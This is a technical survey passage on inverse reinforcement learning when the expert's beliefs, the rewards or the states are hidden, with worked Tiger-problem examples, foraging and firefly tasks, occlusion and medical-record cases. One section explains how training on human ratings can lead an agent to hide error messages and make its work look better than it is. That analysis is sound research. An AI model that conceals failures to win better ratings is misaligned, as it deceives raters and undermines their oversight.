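A learner that knows exactly how reliable an expert's senses are can still infer the wrong beliefs, because the expert may misjudge that reliability. For example, people who hear well but distrust their hearing keep listening after the evidence is good enough. A learner that assumes their beliefs are accurate can explain the extra listening only by adjusting the reward, so it concludes that they are unusually afraid of mistakes.

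### The same behaviour with two explanations

In the Tiger problem, a simplified expert listens for growls and opens the door on the opposite side as soon as the expected reward for doing so is positive. The prize is worth 10, and the expert assigns a penalty of P to meeting the tiger. The expert opens a door after two growls from the same side, but not after one.

Let q be the hearing accuracy that the expert assumes, and let o = q/(1 − q) be the corresponding odds. After one growl the expert's odds that the tiger is on that side are o, and after two that agree they are o². Opening the opposite door has a positive expected reward when the odds are above P/10. The behaviour therefore implies

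10o ≤ P < 10o²

| Assumed accuracy | Belief after two growls that agree | Penalties that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 15 to 22.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 23 to 54 |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 57 to 321 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 190 to 3,610 |

The penalty ranges for 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85 don't overlap, but penalties between 190 and 321 fit both 0.85 and 0.95. An expert who assumes 0.70 and fears a penalty of 30 acts exactly like one who assumes 0.85 and fears a penalty of 70, whatever growls they hear, so longer recordings don't help distinguish them.

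The difference matters if the expert's beliefs change. Suppose both experts learn that the true accuracy is 0.85. For the expert who fears a penalty of 30, opening a door after one growl now has an expected reward of 8.5 − 4.5 = 4, so it listens only once. The expert who fears a penalty of 70 still listens twice.

Random mistakes can help distinguish the two experts. Suppose the log-odds of opening a door instead of listening again equal the expected reward for opening it, divided by a temperature of 5. Both experts then open a door 40 per cent of the time after one growl. With a lead of two growls, the expert who assumes 0.70 opens a door 68 per cent of the time, and the one who assumes 0.85 opens a door 82 per cent.

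If the learner doesn't know the temperature, the ambiguity returns. An expert with an assumed accuracy of 0.85, a penalty of 82 and a temperature of 9.5 also produces the frequencies of 40 and 68 per cent. To rule out this explanation, the learner has to look at the rare cases where the expert reaches a lead of three, because there the two explanations give different frequencies, 80 and 73 per cent. The conclusion also depends on having the right formula for the expert's mistakes.

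### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists face this problem when an animal performs a task worse than it could. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that such an animal is rational in that it maximises its expected reward under its own model of the task, though that model may be wrong. Inverse rational control infers both the animal's model and its reward. IRL usually infers only the reward and takes the model as known, while inverse optimal control, as they use the term, does the reverse.

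Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, acknowledge that this problem is generally ill-posed but argue that a sufficiently constrained model makes it solvable. They restrict the model to a family of POMDPs indexed by a short list of numbers θ. Some of the numbers set rewards and costs, and the others set the transition and observation probabilities that the expert assumes. The expert knows the structure of the task but may have the wrong numbers. For the simplified Tiger expert, θ would be the pair (P, q).

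For each θ, the learner can work out the beliefs the expert would hold and the policy it would follow. It then looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. When the learner can reconstruct the beliefs exactly, this means maximising

Σ log π(aₜ|bₜ; θ)

The learner may be able to separate a reward parameter such as P from a model parameter such as q, because a reward parameter affects only the policy π, while a model parameter also affects the beliefs bₜ.

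### A foraging test

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that moves between two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light is a noisy signal of whether food is present. The animal can travel, wait, or press a button to open the box at its location. It receives a small reward for resting at a middle location.

The simulated animal had the wrong numbers for every feature of the environment:

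| Quantity | True values | Animal's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears, boxes 1 and 2 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears, boxes 1 and 2 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.08 |
| The two settings for the coloured light | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.66 |

With food worth 1, the rewards were −0.3 for pressing the button, −0.2 for each step of travel, and 0.2 for resting. The learner had to infer these rewards and the animal's assumptions from 5,000 time steps of data, which included everything the animal saw.

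Even so, the learner could not calculate the animal's beliefs exactly. The model divides the possible beliefs into a limited number of levels and lets the animal drift at random between neighbouring ones. Wu and colleagues therefore used expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current θ to calculate how probable each sequence of beliefs is, given the record.
2. Change θ to make the record more probable, averaged over those sequences.

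The likelihood rises to a maximum, which may be only local. The animal's policy is slightly random, with a temperature of 0.2, because the likelihood of a fully deterministic policy has no usable gradient.

The inferred parameters were close to the true ones, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the animal's. Wu and colleagues show this in plots without giving numerical errors, and attribute the remaining differences to the limited data. A second simulated animal with the inferred parameters chose each action about as often as the original and spent about as long at each location. The match in parameters is stronger evidence than this match in behavior, because animals with different parameters could behave alike. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that an animal that expects food to appear more often should open boxes more often, but a higher cost of pressing the button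 cancels this out.

### Catching fireflies

Dividing beliefs into levels becomes impractical when positions and speeds are continuous. For such tasks, Daptardar and colleagues trained neural networks in advance for the whole family of POMDPs. One network chooses an action and another estimates its value. Both take θ as an input along with the belief, and training draws new values of θ at random, so the networks learn what an expert with any given rewards and assumptions would do. The learner then keeps the networks fixed and adjusts θ to fit the recorded behaviour, without solving a new planning problem for each θ.

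Their task comes from experiments in virtual reality. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop there. The moving texture of the ground gives a noisy impression of speed but provides no landmarks, so the agent has to keep track of its position and its uncertainty about that position. The model represents the agent's belief as a Gaussian distribution and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard approximation.

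Here the experimenter knows where the agent is and what it does, but not what it perceives, because some of the noise arises inside its nervous system. Daptardar and colleagues fill in the most probable observation at each step. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, a later paper with the same title, average over many possible sequences of observations instead. Using 50 sampled sequences, they maximise

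Σ Σ [log O(oₜ|sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ|bₜ; θ)]

where the sums run over the samples and the time steps. The O term is the probability of the sampled observation oₜ in the true state sₜ. The samples come from the distribution that the previous estimate of θ implies, given the recorded states and actions.

The Tiger problem shows why averaging is better. With an accuracy of 0.85, the expert's first two growls disagree about a quarter of the time, so it has to keep listening. If a learner that knows where the tiger is but can't hear the growls fills in the most probable growl each time, they all come from the correct side. A round with four growls then looks like a very cautious expert waiting for four that agree. Averaging allows for the possibility that the first two disagreed.

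Kwon and colleagues used records of 500 fireflies, each with about 5 to 15 time points, which is a realistic amount because subjects repeat the task hundreds of times. The estimated parameters closely matched the true ones, though this was again shown in a plot without reporting numerical errors. With more data, the peak of the likelihood moved closer to the true values. In the 2019 tests, the true value was within the 95 per cent confidence interval in almost all cases. However, the parameters Daptardar and colleagues describe for those tests concern movement and noise, so the tests provide little evidence that the method can separate beliefs from rewards.

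All these experiments used simulated agents from the family the learner was searching, but a real animal may not belong to that family. Daptardar and colleagues note that a good fit doesn't prove that the animal belongs to it, and that a richer family requires more computation and is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues suggest expanding the family to include agents with mistaken beliefs about the structure of the task, such as a superstition that two independent sources of food are linked.

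### Assuming that the expert's model is correct

Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, avoid the confound by assuming that the expert knows the true environment and the learner doesn't. The same parameters then affect both the expert's actions and the observations that follow them, so the likelihood is the product of their probabilities. In the Tiger problem, the recorded growls give the learner some information about hearing accuracy even without the expert's actions. The actions add more, because an expert who acts on a single growl must have good hearing or little fear of the tiger.

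They tested this on a version of the Tiger problem with four unknowns, using 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The table compares estimates from the observations alone with estimates that also use the expert's choices:

| Quantity | True value | Average error, observations only | Average error, with the expert's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tiger is on the left | 0.6 | −0.039 | −0.009 |
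| Accuracy, tiger on the left | 0.85 | −0.151 | −0.034 |
| Accuracy, tiger on the right | 0.85 | −0.193 | −0.042 |
| Reward for meeting the tiger | −100 | – | +13.5 |

The better estimates led to much better policies. The expert earned a reward of 1.15 per step, and policies based on both kinds of data earned 1.04. Policies based on the observations alone lost 8.58 per step because some of them were disastrous.

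On average, the estimates that used the expert's choices were slightly too low for both the expert's hearing accuracy and the size of the tiger penalty. These errors partly offset each other, as in the simplified example. But Makino and Takeuchi's prior also favoured lower accuracy and a smaller penalty, so it may have caused both errors.

In a larger test, a simulated ticket machine had to understand customers through unreliable speech recognition. The model had 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters. As before, using the expert's choices gave significantly better results than using the observations alone, but the learned policies did not perform as well as the expert.

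The method cannot represent an expert that is mistaken about its environment. It fits a single accuracy to both the growls and the expert's response to them, although the accuracy the expert assumes may differ from the true one.

### Assuming that the reward is known

The opposite approach is to specify the reward and infer the expert's biases. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general framework for choosing which parts of an expert to specify and which to infer. Its main example measures how consistently an expert picks good actions, how optimistic its model of the world is, and how readily it changes its beliefs.

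In a simulation, doctors can either order another test or stop and make a diagnosis. The reward is −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for an incorrect one. Each test is 70 per cent accurate. An unbiased doctor diagnoses the disease after three positive tests. Two biased doctors diagnose it after only two. One overreacts to the test results, while the other interprets them correctly but requires less evidence before stopping.

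Bayesian IRL assumes that both doctors are unbiased, so it attributes their early diagnoses to a smaller penalty for mistakes. The true ratio of the reward for an incorrect diagnosis to that for a correct one is −3.60. The inferred ratios were −2.70 for the doctor who overreacts and −2.60 for the one who stops too easily, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. Both estimates are wrong, and they are too similar to show that the doctors have different biases. When Jarrett and colleagues specified the reward and inferred the biases from 1,000 simulated patients, they could tell the two doctors apart.

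Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors decided whether to order brain scans. The doctors appeared much less optimistic about patients over 75 than about patients in general. This result depends on a reward that the researchers chose, which subtracts 1 for each scan and adds 2.5 for reaching 90 per cent certainty. If doctors value certainty differently for older patients, that preference would show up as a difference in optimism. The researchers describe the inferred biases as an "as-if" interpretation and don't claim to explain how doctors actually think.

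### Tests that need no observation model

Revealed-preference methods come from economics, where they test whether any set of preferences could explain what a shopper buys at different prices. A shopper who must choose between tea and coffee fails this test by buying tea when coffee is cheaper and coffee when tea is cheaper. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that purchases of many goods fit some utility function that increases with the amount of each good exactly when a finite set of linear inequalities has a solution.

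Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's comparison of an expert's strategies across environments is a test of this kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* states it as two conditions on the rewards Rₘ and information costs Cₘ in each environment m:

- **No improving action switches.** Given how often each state s accompanies the expert's action a, no other action a' would earn more on average: Σ Pₘ(s|a)[Rₘ(s,a) − Rₘ(s,a')] ≥ 0.
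- **No improving attention cycles.** In each environment, the information the expert gathered there is worth at least as much, after subtracting its cost, as the information it gathered in any other.

A constant reward with zero information cost always satisfies both conditions. The test is much less informative when the rewards and the costs are both unknown. The monograph recommends requiring each inequality to hold by a margin, or using independent knowledge of either the rewards or the costs.

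For example, suppose the expert receives a penalty of 1 for each growl it listens for and no penalty for opening the correct door, and the learner knows how long the expert listens. In one game, the expert waits for a lead of two growls, which takes 2.68 growls on average, and then opens the tiger's door 3 per cent of the time. In another, it opens a door after one growl and finds the tiger 15 per cent of the time. Waiting for a lead of two takes 1.68 more growls on average and reduces the chance of a mistake by 12 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for a mistake is more than about 14. The learner can therefore infer that this penalty is at least about 14 in the first game and at most about 14 in the second.

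This calculation doesn't require the learner to know the expert's hearing accuracy, but it assumes that the expert knows it. An expert who wrongly thinks its accuracy is 0.70 expects to need 3.45 growls to get a lead of two, and to be wrong 16 per cent of the time even with that lead. If a mistake cost 16, this expert would open a door after one growl, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the cost was at most 14. So although the learner doesn't need to model the expert's senses, it can still mistake the expert's false beliefs for unusual preferences.

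### What behaviour can separate

For a fully observed problem, Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy shows how serious the confound is. If the expert assumes transition probabilities T̂, which may be wrong, the rewards that fit its policy π are

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

for any function v. Such rewards exist for every T̂. With v = 0 the transition probabilities disappear from the formula, so the reward λ log π(a|s) fits the policy whatever the expert believes. A learner who allows any state-action reward therefore can't find out anything about the expert's beliefs about transitions from a single policy.

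Rawat and Rust reach a similar conclusion by counting. The policy provides |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. Even after leaving out one reward per state, the unknowns are the discount factor, |S|(|A| − 1) rewards and |S|²|A| transition probabilities. In the two-room example, the policy provides only 2 numbers for 11 unknowns, or 7 once we allow for probabilities that must add up to 1.

Hidden states restrict the reward. A belief's reward is an average over the hidden states, so the expected reward for opening a door must change linearly with the belief. A reward for copying the expert's policy usually violates this restriction. The restriction distinguished the two Tiger experts who made random mistakes.

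Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but it lets the learner estimate the probabilities from data and then infer only the reward, with an anchor action or some other restriction. They also describe a case in which researchers knew the reward and inferred the beliefs instead. Professional tennis players presumably want to win each game, so a server's reward is 1 for winning it and 0 otherwise. By restricting the form of the beliefs somewhat, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

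An experimenter has more options. Each of these would help with the simplified Tiger expert:

- **Setting the rewards.** If the experimenter fixes the prize at 10 and the penalty at 100, the expert's behaviour implies an assumed accuracy between 0.76 and 0.91. This works only if the expert cares about nothing else, such as the embarrassment of being wrong.
- **Stating the odds.** The experimenter can skip the growls and tell the expert the probability that the tiger is on the left. An expert who fears a penalty of 30 opens the right-hand door once this probability is above 0.75, and one who fears 70 waits until it is above 0.875. Their assumptions about hearing no longer matter.
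- **Varying the noise.** The experimenter can replace the growls with a signal whose accuracy the expert knows, and gradually make it more accurate. The accuracy at which the expert begins to act on one signal reveals the penalty. Secretly changing the noise wouldn't work as well, because the expert would continue to apply its old assumption.
- **Asking for beliefs.** After one growl, an expert who assumes 0.70 should report that probability, and one who assumes 0.85 should report 0.85. People may be bad at stating probabilities, however, and animals can't be asked.

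Even a learner who knows the expert's beliefs exactly still faces the ambiguity from potential shaping, now under the transitions that the expert assumes.

### Human raters with incomplete information

The same confound affects AI systems that learn from human ratings. A rater may see an AI agent's final report but not everything the agent did to produce it. The rating then depends on both what the rater wants and what the rater believes happened.

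Suppose an agent installs software and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1 to the rater and a failure 0. Without an error message, the rater is 90 per cent sure the installation worked and gives a rating of 0.9. With an error message, the rating is 0. If the agent reports every error, its average rating is 0.45. If it hides them, its average rating is 0.9, although it succeeds no more often. A learner that assumes the rater sees everything will infer that the rater dislikes error messages, and will train the agent to hide them.

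Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They prove that, under certain conditions, training produces agents that make their performance look better than it is or put unnecessary effort into impressing the rater. They also study a learner who knows what the rater saw and how the rater forms beliefs. In some cases, the ratings then determine the rater's true reward up to a constant, but in others further ambiguity remains.

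The installation example has such an ambiguity. A success and a hidden failure look identical to the rater, so the rating of 0.9 reveals only the weighted average of the values the rater assigns to them. The rating fits a rater who values a success at 1 and a hidden failure at 0, but it fits equally well a rater who values both at 0.9 and doesn't care whether the software works as long as no error appears. To tell these raters apart, the learner has to show them the full record of some installations or change what they believe about a clean report.

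## When the learner sees less than the expert

Incomplete information can lead a learner to misjudge an expert, just as it can lead a rater to misjudge an agent. A camera may cover only part of a robot's route, a GPS trace contains positions but no actions, and hospital records leave out what a doctor noticed at the bedside. The expert's behaviour may then look careless or random, although it made sense given what the expert knew.

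### Hidden and noisy demonstrations

Suppose a camera films room A but not room B. When the expert is in A, it leaves 80 per cent of the time, and when it is in B, it stays 80 per cent of the time. The expert therefore spends only a fifth of its time in A, but the footage shows it only there. A learner that treats the footage as a complete record will conclude that the expert likes A, although the state-only reward that fits the expert's behaviour is higher in B.

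In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, Bogert and Doshi studied a robot that must get past two patrolling robots but sees only part of their routes. According to *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), their learner matches feature expectations over the visible states only. In the two-room example, this is enough if the learner knows how many steps have passed, because any step not spent in A was spent in B.

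Visible states alone are not enough to infer which hidden states an expert prefers. Suppose a patroller leaves the camera's view at a fork, takes either a short or a long route, and then reappears. Because of random delays, the short route takes three steps on 60 per cent of trips and four on the rest, while the long route takes five steps on 60 per cent of trips and four on the rest. Over 100 trips, the patroller is out of view for three steps 48 times, four steps 40 times and five steps 12 times. The visible states are the same for both routes, but the lengths of the absences are evidence that the patroller usually takes the short one.

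Later work uses such evidence by averaging over everything the expert might have done while out of sight. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) calls the method HiddenDataEM. It applies expectation–maximisation, the procedure Wu and colleagues used for an animal's hidden beliefs, and alternates between two steps:

1. For each recorded fragment Y, use the current reward weights α to calculate the probability P(H|Y; α) of every possible completion H. Average the feature counts of the completed trajectories using these probabilities.
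2. Find the maximum-entropy reward weights that match the averaged counts.

In the example, the learner might start by assuming the patroller takes each route half the time. It then assigns half of the 40 ambiguous absences to the short route. That route's estimated share of the trips becomes (48 + 20)/100, or 68 per cent. Repeating the calculation with 68 per cent gives 75 per cent, then 78 per cent, and the estimate converges to 80 per cent. For a soft-optimal patroller with λ = 1, the short route is therefore worth log 4, or 1.39, more than the long one.

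Averaging cannot add information missing from the record, so if both routes always took four steps, the learner would end with whatever share it assumed at the start.

Bogert and Doshi, in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, extended the approach to several robots, which may block each other from view. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) gives a Bayesian version, which looks for the reward that maximises

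P(R) Π Σ P(Y,Z|R)

where the product runs over the recorded fragments Y and the sum over the possible hidden parts Z. The paper cites earlier results in which inferring the hidden parts improved the learned reward, because informative choices may occur out of sight.

Noise causes a different error. If a tracking program places a pedestrian a metre to the left of their true position, someone walking beside a flower bed appears to walk through it, and the learner will underestimate how much people avoid flower beds. Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, treat the pedestrian's true position sₜ as a hidden variable and the tracker's output uₜ as a noisy observation of it. The pedestrian knows where they are, and only the learner is unsure. A path s then has probability

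P(s|u) ∝ exp(Σ [α·φ(sₜ) + ω log p(uₜ|sₜ)])

The first term favours paths with a high reward, and the second favours paths close to the tracker's output. With ω = 1, the learner uses the assumed error distribution p without adjustment. Kitani and colleagues fit ω along with the reward weights, so an unreliable tracker gets a lower weight. For example, if one position makes the output e² (about 7.4) times as likely as another does, a weight of 0.5 reduces this factor to e (about 2.7).

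The experiment used 92 videos of people approaching a car, leaving one or walking through the scene. The 40 features included the type of ground and the distance to objects such as buildings. The learned reward predicted test paths better than a model that looks only one step ahead and one that counts how often people made each move at each location. It also predicted that people would keep to the pavement even where cutting across a car park was shorter. These forecasts didn't use the tracker's output, so they are better evidence for the learned preferences than for the treatment of noise.

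### Records without actions

For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, the maximum-likelihood objective is the expert's expected discounted reward minus the soft value V(s₀) of the starting state. The soft value depends on the reward and the environment but not on the recording. If the reward depends only on the state, calculating the expert's reward requires only the states the expert visited, so the learner can find the best state-only reward without knowing any of the expert's actions.

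Zeng and colleagues state as a lemma that, with a state-only reward, maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the gap between the soft value of the best policy and that of the expert's policy. The expert's soft value includes the entropy of the expert's actions, which the learner may not be able to calculate from states. But this entropy is the same for every reward the learner considers, so it doesn't affect the choice of reward.

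Leaving out the actions can help when the learner's body differs from the expert's. In a variant of their transfer test, Zeng and colleagues trained the disabled robot directly on the undamaged robot's demonstration. Their state-only method scored 222, compared with 320 for training on the true reward. f-IRL, which also learns state-only rewards, scored 189, while AIRL scored −5 and IQ-Learn scored −12.

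An action-dependent reward needs the actions, or at least their probabilities. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

P(a|s,s') ∝ T(s'|s,a) π(a|s)

In the original two-room example, a change of room always means "move". Suppose instead that each action has the opposite effect 10 per cent of the time. An expert who gets a reward of 1 per move chooses to move on 73 per cent of steps but changes rooms on only 68 per cent. A learner that counts every change of room as a move will infer a reward of 0.78. Expectation–maximisation over the actions recovers the 73 per cent and therefore the correct reward of 1.

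This works because the two actions have different effects. If the expert could walk or hop to the other room with the same result, a record of states would never show which it preferred. A state-only reward also wouldn't help with an expert who simply likes moving, because that expert would again appear nearly indifferent between the rooms.

Other signals can partly replace the missing actions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017), the learner listens to a patrolling robot that it cannot always see. The sound of the robot's movement depends on both its state and its action, so the learner treats both as hidden and averages over them. The problem is not convex, so the search may stop at a local optimum.

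### A learner with poorer sensors

Sometimes the learner has to perform the expert's task without being able to see everything the expert saw. Imitation can then teach exactly the wrong behaviour. Suppose an expert in the Tiger problem can see the tiger, so it opens the correct door at every step and never listens. With a discount factor of 0.75, its feature counts are 0 for listening, 4 for the prize and 0 for the tiger. A learner that can't see the tiger might consider two policies:

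| Policy | Listen | Prize | Tiger | Distance from expert's counts | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a random door every time | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | −180 |
| Wait for a lead of two growls | 3.23 | 0.749 | 0.0233 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

The reckless policy matches the expert more closely. The demonstrations also make listening look undesirable, because the expert never does it.

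Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, call this difference in knowledge "information asymmetry". They address it by giving the learner a partial description of the task as well as the demonstrations. Their 2021 method uses a reward linear in the features, while the 2023 version, the fixed-memory method for POMDPs, allows any differentiable function.

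For a linear reward, the method looks for the weights α and policy π that solve

min over α, max over π, of H(π) + α·(μ(π) − μ_E)

where H is the causal entropy. The learner's policy can depend only on its own observations and memory, so an exact match with the expert's counts μ_E may be impossible. The method therefore includes the mismatch in the objective instead of requiring it to be zero. As in an MDP, it alternates between finding the best policy for the current weights and shifting the weights towards features that are more common in the demonstrations than under that policy.

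It finds the policy with the fixed-memory planner. Each of the planner's linear programs allows violations of the linearised constraints at a high penalty, so it always has a solution.

The designer writes the task description in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the Tiger problem, the description could require that, with a probability of at least 0.95, the learner avoids the tiger until it has found the prize. Opening a door at random or after a single growl would violate this requirement, so the learner would have to keep listening, even though the expert never listened.

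To enforce the requirement, Djeumou and colleagues combine the POMDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the task. They identify the combined states in which the agent has satisfied the requirement. The probability of reaching one of these states is a sum of undiscounted visit counts, so the requirement adds a linear constraint to each program. The learner may also violate this constraint, at a penalty.

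One test used a maze of 14 cells, in which the agent sees only the walls around it and slips 10 per cent of the time. An expert with full information averaged a reward of 48.22, and one with the learner's sensors averaged 47.83, so the limited sensors alone reduced the expert's reward very little. But without a task description, memoryless policies learned from the fully informed expert did 57 per cent worse than those learned from the expert with limited sensors. With ten memory nodes, the loss was 18 per cent. When the designer added a task description requiring the agent to avoid the maze's traps with a probability of at least 0.9, the choice of expert made almost no difference.

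In a harder game, called Avoid, the agent had to reach an exit without being detected by two players whose routes it did not know. The agent failed to learn the game from demonstrations alone, but it learned an optimal policy after the designer required it to reach the exit undetected with a probability above 0.98.

The largest test of the full learning method used a simulated ground vehicle in a village, with 3,350 states and 944 observations. The vehicle could see only four grid cells in each direction and identified the terrain correctly 90 per cent of the time. A person drove it to a destination ten times. The driver preferred road to grass and grass to gravel, but often crossed gravel. The designer required at least a 0.9 probability that the vehicle would stay off gravel until it reached its destination. The learned policy avoided gravel only when this requirement was included.

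Much of the improvement in these tests probably came from the designer's requirement, which gave the learner direct information about the largest penalty. The reward used to score the vehicle was −30 for each step on gravel, compared with −2 for grass. The requirement may also distort the learned reward. If the driver crosses gravel more often than the constrained policy does, the learner raises the weight on gravel. An agent that later used this reward without the requirement might seek out gravel.

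### Variables missing from the data

A learner may have a complete record of some variables and no record of others that the expert used. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard method will infer that B is better for all patients and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. Under the soft-optimal model with λ = 1, it would assign B a value log 3 (about 1.10) higher than A's, even for patients who need A.

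Benac and colleagues don't try to reconstruct the missing variable. They assume that the experts are nearly optimal and estimate how much extra information would make their decisions consistent with that assumption. Their method gives each episode n its own adjustment zₙ to a shared reward:

R(x,a) + Σ κ(x,μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

Here x is the recorded part of the state. The function κ is close to 1 near a centre μₖ and close to 0 far away, so each number in zₙ makes one action more or less attractive in one region. The method measures the missing information by adding up the absolute values in zₙ. This sum would mean little if the model could multiply zₙ by an arbitrary factor, because with a larger factor, smaller values in zₙ would have the same effect.

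The learner first fits the shared reward with every adjustment set to zero. It then fixes that reward and looks for small adjustments that explain the decisions it doesn't explain. This order prevents the adjustments from explaining anything that the recorded variables can explain alone.

The table shows how often the model's action matched the expert's. For the navigation tasks, the figures cover only the regions where the hidden variables affected the expert's choice.

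| Task | Shared reward only | With adjustments | Average size of zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision, one hidden variable | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment, all but one variable recorded | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment, only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
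| Intensive care, all available variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, only time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results are the strongest evidence that the measure works, because the amount of hidden information is known. The adjustments were about the same size whenever there was one hidden variable, and more than twice as large when there were two. In the intensive care data on treatment for low blood pressure, adding weak predictors barely changed the size of the adjustments, while adding all the available variables more than halved it.

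The method sets each adjustment using the decisions it has to explain, so the higher match rates are less impressive than they look. The remaining 5.63 in the intensive care data could reflect unrecorded bedside observations. It could equally reflect doctors' disagreements or mistakes, which the method assumes don't occur.

### Memory missing from the data

An expert may also follow a plan whose current stage does not appear in the data. Suppose a robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order, crossing a hallway between them. In the same part of the hallway, it sometimes turns towards B and sometimes towards D. A learner that ignores the robot's memory will infer that the robot is wandering without much preference.

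A reward machine can represent this kind of task. It is a graph like a finite state controller, but each node determines which events earn a reward rather than which action to take. In the machine for the patrol task, entering A leads to a node where the next goal is to enter B. The expert knows the current node, while the learner sees only the expert's state and actions and a label for each location.

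Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, recover such machines from the behaviour of a soft-optimal expert. They start from its action probabilities in each state after each possible history of labels. If two histories lead to different probabilities in the same state, the expert must be at different nodes. Their algorithm then has three steps:

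1. Collect all pairs of histories that must end at different nodes.
2. Use a logic solver to look for a one-node graph that separates every pair, and add nodes one at a time until it finds a graph that does.
3. Treat each combination of state and node as a state in an ordinary MDP, and infer the rewards there.

Histories of length |S|u² are provably always enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For a patrol of 16 cells with a four-node machine, this gives a length of 256, but in practice histories of length 6 were enough. The solver took 7 seconds, or less than 1 second when the learner could also assume that staying longer in a room never changes the node.

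In a final example, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Success earns 1 per step forever, while the forbidden arrangement earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and the learner can't tell success from failure by watching what it does next. More than 1,000 graphs with up to four nodes fit the robot's behaviour. The smallest has three nodes and represents success and failure with the same node.

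These results assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly after every history up to the chosen length. Shehab and colleagues leave the use of a limited number of demonstrations to future work.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the hidden state includes the reward. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced the idea in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* includes among IRL problems with partial observability. A person and a robot act in the same environment and share the person's reward, but only the person knows it. The robot therefore faces a POMDP in which the person's actions provide observations of the reward. Suppose the robot can bring tea or coffee, with a reward of 10 for the right drink and −10 for the wrong one, and assigns each drink a probability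 of one half of being right. Guessing has an expected reward of 0. If asking reduces the reward by 1 and gets a correct answer 90 per cent of the time, asking first has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. A robot that inferred a single reward from past behaviour and treated it as certain would never ask. The person also has a reason to choose actions that reveal the reward, like the teachers in the experiments by Ho, Littman and colleagues.
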